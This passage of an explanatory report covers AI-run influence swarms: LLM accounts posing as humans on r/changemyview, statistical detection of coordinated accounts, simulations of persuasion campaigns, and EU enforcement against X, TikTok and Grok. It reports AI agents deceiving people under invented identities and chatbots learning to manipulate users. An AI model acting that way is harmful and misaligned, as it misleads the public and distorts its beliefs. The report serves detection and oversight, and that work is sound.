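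More careful accounts can last for months, as the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit showed. Starting in late 2024, researchers had language models post comments under invented identities in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Like IntelEye, the researchers said they were studying a risk, and in both cases real users argued with machines without having agreed to take part. There was also less reason for the Reddit accounts to promote one another than for the fox8 bots, so they left fewer connections for an investigator to find.

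### How investigators detect coordination

If individual posts look human, investigators can compare accounts. They first choose traces, which are recorded actions that two accounts may have in common, such as sharing a link, using a phrase or posting in the same minute. The best trace depends on the operator's habits. Agents that reword every post will have little wording in common but may still post the same links. In one network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, which Meta removed, accounts posted identical narratives in very short succession. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary, the operators renamed a set of dormant Pages at the same time, just before their campaign.

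Next, investigators calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure is

sim(i, j) = Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ / √(Σₖ aᵢₖ² · Σₖ aⱼₖ²)

Here aᵢₖ is the weight of link k for account i, or zero if the account never shared that link. In the simplest version, every link an account shared has a weight of 1, so two accounts that each shared 50 links and have five in common score 5 / 50 = 0.1. Investigators usually give rare links more weight, because two accounts that share an obscure website have more in common than two that share the day's main news story.

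They then draw a network with each account as a point and a line between any two accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Clusters of connected accounts become candidates for closer inspection.

To set the threshold, investigators need to know how much similarity would arise by chance. Suppose every account shares 50 links chosen at random from the same 10,000. Two accounts will have 0.25 links in common on average, and the chance that they have five or more is about 4.6 in a million. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a threshold of five shared links would flag about two pairs by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and it would flag more than two million of them.

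In practice, some links are more popular than others, which makes accidental overlap much more common. Investigators can account for this by randomly shuffling which accounts shared which links, while keeping the number of links each account shared and the number of accounts that shared each link the same. Repeating this many times shows how much similarity between accounts would arise from link popularity and account activity alone. Investigators should shuffle only within short time periods, since otherwise accounts that merely reacted to the same news event will appear coordinated.

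### Rare swarms and false alarms

Even a good detector will mostly flag genuine users if swarms are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector flags 90% of the swarm accounts (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others. It would flag 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 genuine ones.

| | Swarm accounts | Genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
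| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

The detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the swarm, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. A platform that closed every flagged account would remove 11 genuine accounts for each swarm account. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the precision only to about 9%. To reach 90% precision, the detector would have to flag no more than about one genuine account in 10,000.

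Combining evidence from a whole group can achieve this. Suppose investigators sort the million accounts into 50,000 groups of 20 that share traces, and the swarm fills 50 of these groups. The same detector flags about 18 accounts in each swarm group and an average of 0.2 in each genuine group. If investigators act only when a group has at least five flagged accounts, they will find practically all 50 swarm groups. On average, fewer than 0.1 genuine groups will reach the threshold by chance.

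This result depends on the detector's errors being independent, which they often are not. Members of a trade union or a climate campaign may post the same link at the hour their organisers suggested, using wording the organisers supplied. Suppose 100 of the genuine groups consist of such activists and the detector flags each member with a probability of 40%. About 95 of these groups would then reach the threshold. Adding the 50 swarm groups gives about 145 flagged groups, of which only about a third are fake.

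Testing whether the activists' posts matched more often than chance would not clear them, because they did act together, so investigators have to look for deception about who runs the accounts. Meta says it removes networks for using false identities to mislead people, not for what they post. Evidence of a false identity might include a fabricated profile photograph, a purchased account or a connection routed to hide its country. A person who openly belongs to a campaign and posts its slogans has done none of these things. This distinction is harder to apply to what Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, in which real people post AI-written messages that a central organiser has shaped. These people use their real identities, but readers may mistake one organiser's text for the views of many people.

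An outside event can sometimes help distinguish fake groups from genuine ones. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, reported on 1,300 profiles that posed as British and argued about Scottish independence and Brexit. All of them stopped posting for 16 days when Israel struck Iran on 13 June, according to J. Weekly's *Examples of disinformation about Israel*. Real supporters of Scottish independence would have had no reason to all stop posting then, so the silence is good evidence of a common operator in Iran. It is not evidence that AI ran the profiles, since human operators would also have stopped. Cyabra's claim that the profiles reached more than 200 million people is less credible, because that is nearly three times the population of the United Kingdom.

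### Whether platforms can still find them

Meta says detection based on behaviour remains effective against operations that use AI. Every network in its August report used some generative AI, and Meta says it identified them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. This shows that using AI does not automatically hide a network. But like the AI developers' reports, Meta's report covers only the networks the company caught.

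Outside tests suggest that platforms miss a good deal of inauthentic activity. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, found such activity on TikTok posts and reported some of the posts to the company. TikTok removed the activity from those posts, but similar activity persisted on posts the researchers had not reported. This suggests that TikTok could recognise the activity once it was reported but had trouble finding it unaided.

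To estimate independently how many swarms platforms miss, researchers would have to run known fake accounts and count how many stay active. IntelEye unintentionally came close to doing this. Sellek says about 1,000 of its 10,000 accounts worked, which would mean about 90% were unusable. But he did not say how many of those the platforms had blocked and how many already didn't work when IntelEye bought them.

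### Simulated campaigns

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm into a real election to measure its effects, so they build artificial platforms. Menczer's group simulated fake accounts that tried different tactics against an online community. Infiltration, in which fake accounts get members of the community to follow them, was by far the most effective.

Infiltration matters more than flooding (posting in bulk), which multiplies the effect of infiltration but achieves little without it. Suppose 100 fake accounts each post ten times a day. If nobody in the community follows them and the platform does not recommend their posts, members see none of the 1,000 posts. If each account has 50 followers there, the same posts have 50,000 chances a day to be seen. Menczer argues that members of an infiltrated community may come to believe a claim because everyone seems to be saying it, an effect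 psychologists call social proof. A model of how posts spread can't establish that this happens, because it depends on how people react to what they see.

Other simulations use language models to play the audience as well. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, gave 200 agents the opinions of real Reddit users and let them discuss four topics for 50 rounds. They then added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority. These are the shares of the 200 human-like agents that took the added agents' side at the end:

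| Topic | Without added agents | With 80 added agents |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the range of effects as 12.5 to 33.2 points, which leaves out the half-point change on feminism. The paper attributes the differences to the strength of the initial consensus, which it describes as weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. This explanation does not fit the paper's own figures well, because without the added agents, 89.4% of the population ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. The language model may simply criticise capitalism more readily than feminism, whatever user profile it has been given.

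The added agents also made up a large share of participants, at 29% (80 added to 200), compared with 0.1% of accounts in the base-rate example. With five or 20 agents on the abortion topic, the researchers detected no effect. But a single agent among 50 human-like ones raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone saw its posts. If real platforms behave similarly, the ranking system may matter more than the size of the swarm. He and colleagues call their results illustrative.

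### What IO Factory measured

*IO Factory* is a larger simulator that records each step between a post and a change in belief. "Civilians" are the audience, "operators" run the campaign's public accounts, and a manager privately guides the operators. Language models choose what the civilians and operators do. A campaign has ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which side it takes and how persuasive it is. The simulator then changes the civilian's belief by

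Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is how easily that civilian's beliefs change, r is a weight for repeated exposure, λ is an update rate the researchers choose for each belief, d is the direction the post pushes the belief, and γ is the judge's confidence. All beliefs stay between 0 and 10. With invented values of p = 0.5, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, one post would move a civilian's belief by 0.02 points.

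Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two campaigns, with 10,000 civilians in every run. One run in each pair also had 1,000 operators and a manager. The effect, which they call directional lift, is the average movement towards the campaign's goal in the run with operators minus the movement in the run without them.

| Campaign goal | Lift on the 0–10 scale | Share of measured exposures that changed a belief |
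|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

One campaign pursued the first two goals together, and the other pursued the third. All three lifts are statistically significant, which means only that the difference recurs when the simulation is repeated. A real campaign could have a different effect, because the size of the lifts depends on numbers the researchers chose. For example, doubling λ would roughly double the movement from each post. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, which showed only that the software works at that size.

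The more useful output is the record of how each change came about. An investigator can trace a civilian's loss of trust back through the posts she saw to the operator who wrote them, which no outsider can do on X or TikTok. The simulator also records the spread of a topic separately from changes in belief. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but at the end about 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. An investigator who watched only what people posted would have underestimated the insect campaign's effect on their beliefs.

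### Testing detectors on simulated swarms

A simulation provides an exact list of the accounts in a swarm, which real platforms rarely do. Developers could use such lists to train a detector. *IO Factory* does not test one, but its results suggest that a detector trained this way would perform worse on real swarms than on simulated ones. In both campaigns, the simulator's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every run, apparently the highest possible value. A detector trained on this extreme coordination could miss operators who stagger their posts.

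The simulated civilians are a bigger problem, because a detector also has to learn what genuine users look like. In the main runs, the same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote for both the civilians and the operators. Real people sleep, joke, make typing errors and organise protests. A detector trained without examples of activist groups may flag all of them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of simulated civilians, its precision in the base-rate example would be 47%. If it wrongly flags 1% of real users, precision falls to 8%, even though it still finds the same share of the swarm.

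Olejnik and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that the judge's ratings do not establish how people would react, that the results depend on the language model, and that claims about the real world would need to be checked against real observations. Preliminary runs with other models worked, but the operators' stories may differ between models. A detector trained on agents built on Gemma might therefore fail on agents built on DeepSeek.

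A simulator should also reproduce known experimental results. In the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of a chatbot's effect on political opinions disappeared within one month. In He and colleagues' simulation, the population ended up in about the same place whether the added agents were removed after 30 rounds or stayed for all 50. The two results might be compatible, since a round has no fixed length and the simulated agents kept talking to one another. But if simulated people never forget an argument, the model will overestimate how long a campaign's effects last.

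Simulated agents could still help researchers decide which traces to look for. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a campaign to study how coordination arises among agents that share a goal. They measured the scale, intensity and timing of the agents' collaboration, the engagement the agents received, and the spread of their hashtag. If simulated agents tend to repost each other without being told to, for example, investigators can check whether the accounts in a suspected swarm also repost each other.

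The decisive test of a detector trained on simulated swarms is whether it works on real networks that were not used to develop it. The test data should include agents built on several models, as well as genuine campaigns by unions, charities and fans, so that researchers can count false alarms among the people most likely to trigger them. Meta publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, which could supply some of the real cases. If IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts were an experiment to improve detection, the company should have complete records of what its agents did, and releasing them would give researchers a real swarm to test detectors on.

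## European powers to inspect platforms and models

European authorities can order the largest platforms operating in Europe to hand over ranking code, experiment results and internal messages, whereas IntelEye can choose whether to release its agents' records. Outside auditors of TikTok and X had little of this internal evidence, which can reveal a system's objective or a company's intention as well as the system's effects.

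### Powers under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the very large platforms and search engines that must follow the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it enforces those rules (Peers, 2026). According to its enforcement log, the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users, as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The duties begin four months after the company receives notice, so they will apply to ChatGPT from around the end of the year.

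Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender contributes to the risks and whether anyone is exploiting the service with fake accounts. The article covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a company intended a false belief to spread. If an engagement ranker is likely to promote false claims about polling stations, a company that never examined this risk may have broken Article 34 even if no voter stayed at home. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the recommender.

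Under Article 37, each company pays an outside firm to audit its compliance every year. Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions study public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also request internal data, under rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The examples in those rules include data on recommendations and the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature on randomly chosen users. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

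The Commission can demand documents, interview people, enter offices, copy records and order a company to give it access to algorithms and explain them. It can also order a company to keep documents. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules and 1% for giving misleading information.

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and view counts | Researchers and the Commission | What spread, and how far |
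| Results of ranking experiments | Vetted researchers and the Commission | The effect of a change in ranking |
| Ranking code, weights and logs | The Commission | The objective in the formula |
| Launch criteria and internal messages | The Commission and, in criminal cases, prosecutors and judges | The company's objective, and perhaps its intention |

With ranking logs, the Commission could run the test that outsiders could not. It could take 1,000 pairs of posts with equal predicted engagement, one favouring a party and the other opposing it. A pure engagement ranker should put the favourable post first in about 500 pairs. If it did so in 560, the result would be 3.8 standard deviations above what chance would produce:

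z = (560 − 500) / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.8

Inspectors could then search the code for the term that causes the difference. It might be a quality score that happens to favour one side, or a multiplier that somebody attached to particular accounts. To establish intent, they would also need messages or testimony about why somebody added the term.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation outright. An investigator has to show four things:

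1. An AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques had "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused somebody significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

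Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", an investigator does not have to prove what the system was built to achieve. A chatbot trained only on user ratings could fall under the ban if it deceived people into harmful decisions, as the simulated chatbots of Williams and colleagues did. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. But "purposefully" still applies to the techniques, and the article does not specify whose purpose counts. A company could argue that its model learned manipulative behaviour by accident.

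Conversely, a written instruction to deceive users about a medicine would be good evidence of the objective, even if nobody had measured how users responded. The investigator may still have to complete the third step, because the requirement that people take a different decision comes after both alternatives in the sentence.

An investigator must show that a person's decision changed, as well as their belief. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories but did not detectably make people more willing to post in support of them. Those results alone would not show a changed decision.

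Showing that people would otherwise have decided differently usually requires a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a medicine with a suspect chatbot and another 1,000 discuss it with the same model without the operator's prompt. If 60 in the first group stop taking the medicine and 40 in the second do, the suspect chatbot probably caused about 20 of the 60 decisions, though nobody can identify which 20. An estimate like this may be enough, since the article covers groups as well as individuals. Because a real trial of this kind would be unethical, investigators would have to use invented products, as Google DeepMind did, or compare existing users, who may differ in other ways.

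Because the ban requires harm, it is easier to apply to dangerous health advice than to political slant. Someone who stops taking a medicine that works is likely to be injured, but a court could not easily measure any harm from voting for a different party. The ban is also easier to apply to chatbots than to feeds, because ranking genuine posts by predicted engagement may not be a manipulative technique.

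National market surveillance authorities normally enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as xAI does with Grok, the Commission's AI Office can also supervise the system.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk of models

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four named risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

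The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. This is broader than Article 5 because it covers distorted beliefs even if nobody acts on them. The risk also covers what other people could do with the model, so the developer need not intend to manipulate anyone.

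Signatories of the Code have to test for the risk of manipulation, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and report to the AI Office. They have no common threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI has not set its own. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the AI Act's requirements another way.

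The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or with access to its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers must keep documents that include a description of "what the model is designed to optimise for". This would help an outsider audit a slanted chatbot, although it might not show that a chatbot designed to satisfy users had learned to do so by deceiving them.

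### Where the main cases stand

The Commission last updated its log on 6 November 2026. The Paris entry in this table comes from the Straits Times article *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*.

| Case | Opened | Main question | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | Are its checkmarks, advertising records and data access lawful? | Fine in December 2025, action plan accepted in July 2026 |
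| X, recommender | December 2023, extended January 2026 | Did X assess and reduce the feed's risks? | Open, no findings listed |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Open, no findings listed |
| TikTok, elections | December 2024 | Did TikTok assess and reduce risks to elections? | Open, no findings listed |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Does the feed harm users by repeating similar content? | Preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
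| Paris, X and Musk | July 2025 | Did X or its managers manipulate the algorithm? | Judicial investigation since May 2026 |

### What X was fined for

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The Commission found that X sold "verified" checkmarks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings is about whether X's feed promoted false claims or favoured a party.

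The data-access breach, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, made it harder for outsiders to investigate. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists failures that included defining eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewing applications badly, and limiting how much data researchers could collect and for how long. A small quota is a serious obstacle to studying a rare false claim. If one post in 10,000 carries the claim, a researcher limited to 50,000 random posts will find about five, too few to compare how it spread among different groups.

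X promised in its action plan to provide better search functions for its advertising record and more information about each advertisement, according to CDE Almería. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan even though the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall. X has six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan under closer supervision.

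### X's recommender and Grok

The inquiry into X's recommender could address the question that the fine left open. In January 2025, the Commission ordered X to supply internal documents about the recommender and any recent changes to it, to preserve documents about changes during the rest of that year, and to give the Commission access to some of X's APIs. The APIs would let investigators measure how posts spread, while the documents might explain why X had changed the ranking. Although a company can recalculate an old ranking, it cannot recreate deleted messages, so the order to preserve documents matters most for evidence of intention.

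A year later, the Commission extended the inquiry to all systemic risks from X's recommender, including risks from its switch to a Grok-based system, according to IT-Online. If Grok judges what posts say as well as predicting how users will react, inspectors will need to see its training target and any instructions it receives. A list of weights on clicks and replies would not reveal a preference the model had learned from the text of posts.

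The separate Grok inquiry mainly concerns sexualised images of real people, including children, but false or hateful claims were part of its background. In September 2025, the Commission had asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

The case could also decide whether X must assess how Grok affects users' beliefs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X would also have to consider Grok's effects on elections and public debate, and a platform could no longer exclude a chatbot from its risk assessment by calling it a separate service.

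### The Paris investigation

The French case most directly concerns deliberate manipulation of a feed. It began with two complaints in January 2025, described in Observador's *França abre investigação à rede X por suspeita de ingerência estrangeira* (2025). Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, complained about changes to X's algorithm and about Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. A cybersecurity official reported that the algorithm now served large amounts of hateful political content, which the official believed was meant to skew French debate.

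Laurent Buanec, the head of X in France, replied that the company had designed its algorithm to avoid showing users hateful content. Neither complaint is enough to establish the algorithm's objective. Outside audits also found a rightward lean in X's feed but could not determine whether X had created it on purpose.

Prosecutors are investigating suspected tampering with an automated data-processing system and fraudulent extraction of data, in both cases by an organised group. Applying the first of these computer crimes to a platform's own managers is unusual because, unlike a hacker, the owner normally has the right to decide how the system should work. The prosecutors would presumably have to show that somebody had deliberately distorted the system, not just changed it in a way its critics disliked.

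Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors said they aimed to make the platform comply with French law. Such a search can turn up messages that no audit of the feed would reveal, although engineers in the United States may hold the most relevant ones. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This status requires serious or consistent evidence of involvement but is not a conviction. By then the case also covered Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, so even a conviction might have nothing to do with the feed.

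In a book about her dispute with Musk, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in late August for him to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026).

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The TikTok election case is mostly about manipulation by outsiders. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. When the Commission opened its case, it drew on declassified intelligence documents from Romanian authorities, as well as TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents. It was investigating whether TikTok had protected its recommender against coordinated fake accounts and automated use, whether its rules on political advertising were adequate,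 and whether it had allowed for regional and linguistic conditions (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the AUR party through mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The network is evidence that somebody was trying to manipulate the platform, but it doesn't show that the comments won votes or that TikTok wanted Georgescu to win. If TikTok's precautions were poor, the Commission can find a breach without settling either point.

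In October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting information from TikTok and that every later European election was adding to the evidence, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. Evidence from other elections could show whether a weakness was specific to Romania, but adding it after every election leaves the inquiry with no natural end, and the DSA sets no deadline. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament had already called the Commission's response "unacceptably slow" in January.

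In a preliminary finding on "rabbit holes" in November 2026, the Commission said that TikTok's feed still puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. The Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time to choose videos. If it confirms the finding, it will have shown that a form of engagement optimisation outweighs what users say they want.

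The finding concerns mental health and body image, so it does not show that the feed favours any party. But outside researchers had no such records of viewing time when they studied TikTok's skew in the 2024 US election. An authority with those records could check whether Democrats watched hostile videos for longer than their likes suggested.

### The censorship dispute

US officials regard the DSA as a means of censorship. The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders’ systems under DSA* (2026) reports that the fine on X angered the Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American platforms and the American people. Earlier in 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had argued that European demands also restrict Americans' speech, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. Musk called the French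 case a "politically motivated criminal investigation".

Regnier replies that the Commission does not care who wins an election. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* quotes him as saying that it wants the result to reflect citizens' choice, without a technology executive intervening "because of their own preferences". The DSA also requires platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression and to consider fundamental rights when they choose countermeasures.

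The censorship objection is weak against demands for information. Officials can read a ranking formula without removing anyone's post, and none of X's three breaches concerned what users may say. The objection is stronger against the duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse", a term so vague that a company might demote lawful posts to avoid a large fine, even if the Commission never asked it to.

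Politicians' comments also make it harder to show that enforcement is impartial. On 13 October 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Barrot does not run the Paris case, but Musk can cite his remarks and Brousse's book in his defence. An authority could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing its test for political amplification before looking at the data, then applying it equally to posts from each side.

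### Weak audits and limited access

Other critics think the authorities and auditors do too little. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many of the reports' auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven risks at the shopping platform Shein, some related to its recommender, because Deloitte could not obtain all the information about the proceedings.

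Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting found that the shopping platform AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit products were effective enough, although AliExpress had rated its fraud risk "very low". But companies can make such judgements harder to follow from year to year. Several changed their risk scoring in 2026, and Meta merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram into one that was 45% shorter.

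A platform's choice of measure can also hide how much false content remains online. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 95% of the election falsehoods it identified. If it identified only 1,000 of 10,000, it removed 950 and left 9,050 online, so its true removal rate was 9.5%. An auditor who checks only the company's arithmetic would confirm the 95%. To find the lower figure, the auditor would have to have people check a random sample of posts.

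Vetted researchers could do this with internal data, but they have no power to search offices or question employees. Those powers belong to the Commission, which keeps most of its evidence confidential while a case is open. As long as auditors also wait for the Commission, a slow case can leave the public without an independent assessment for years.
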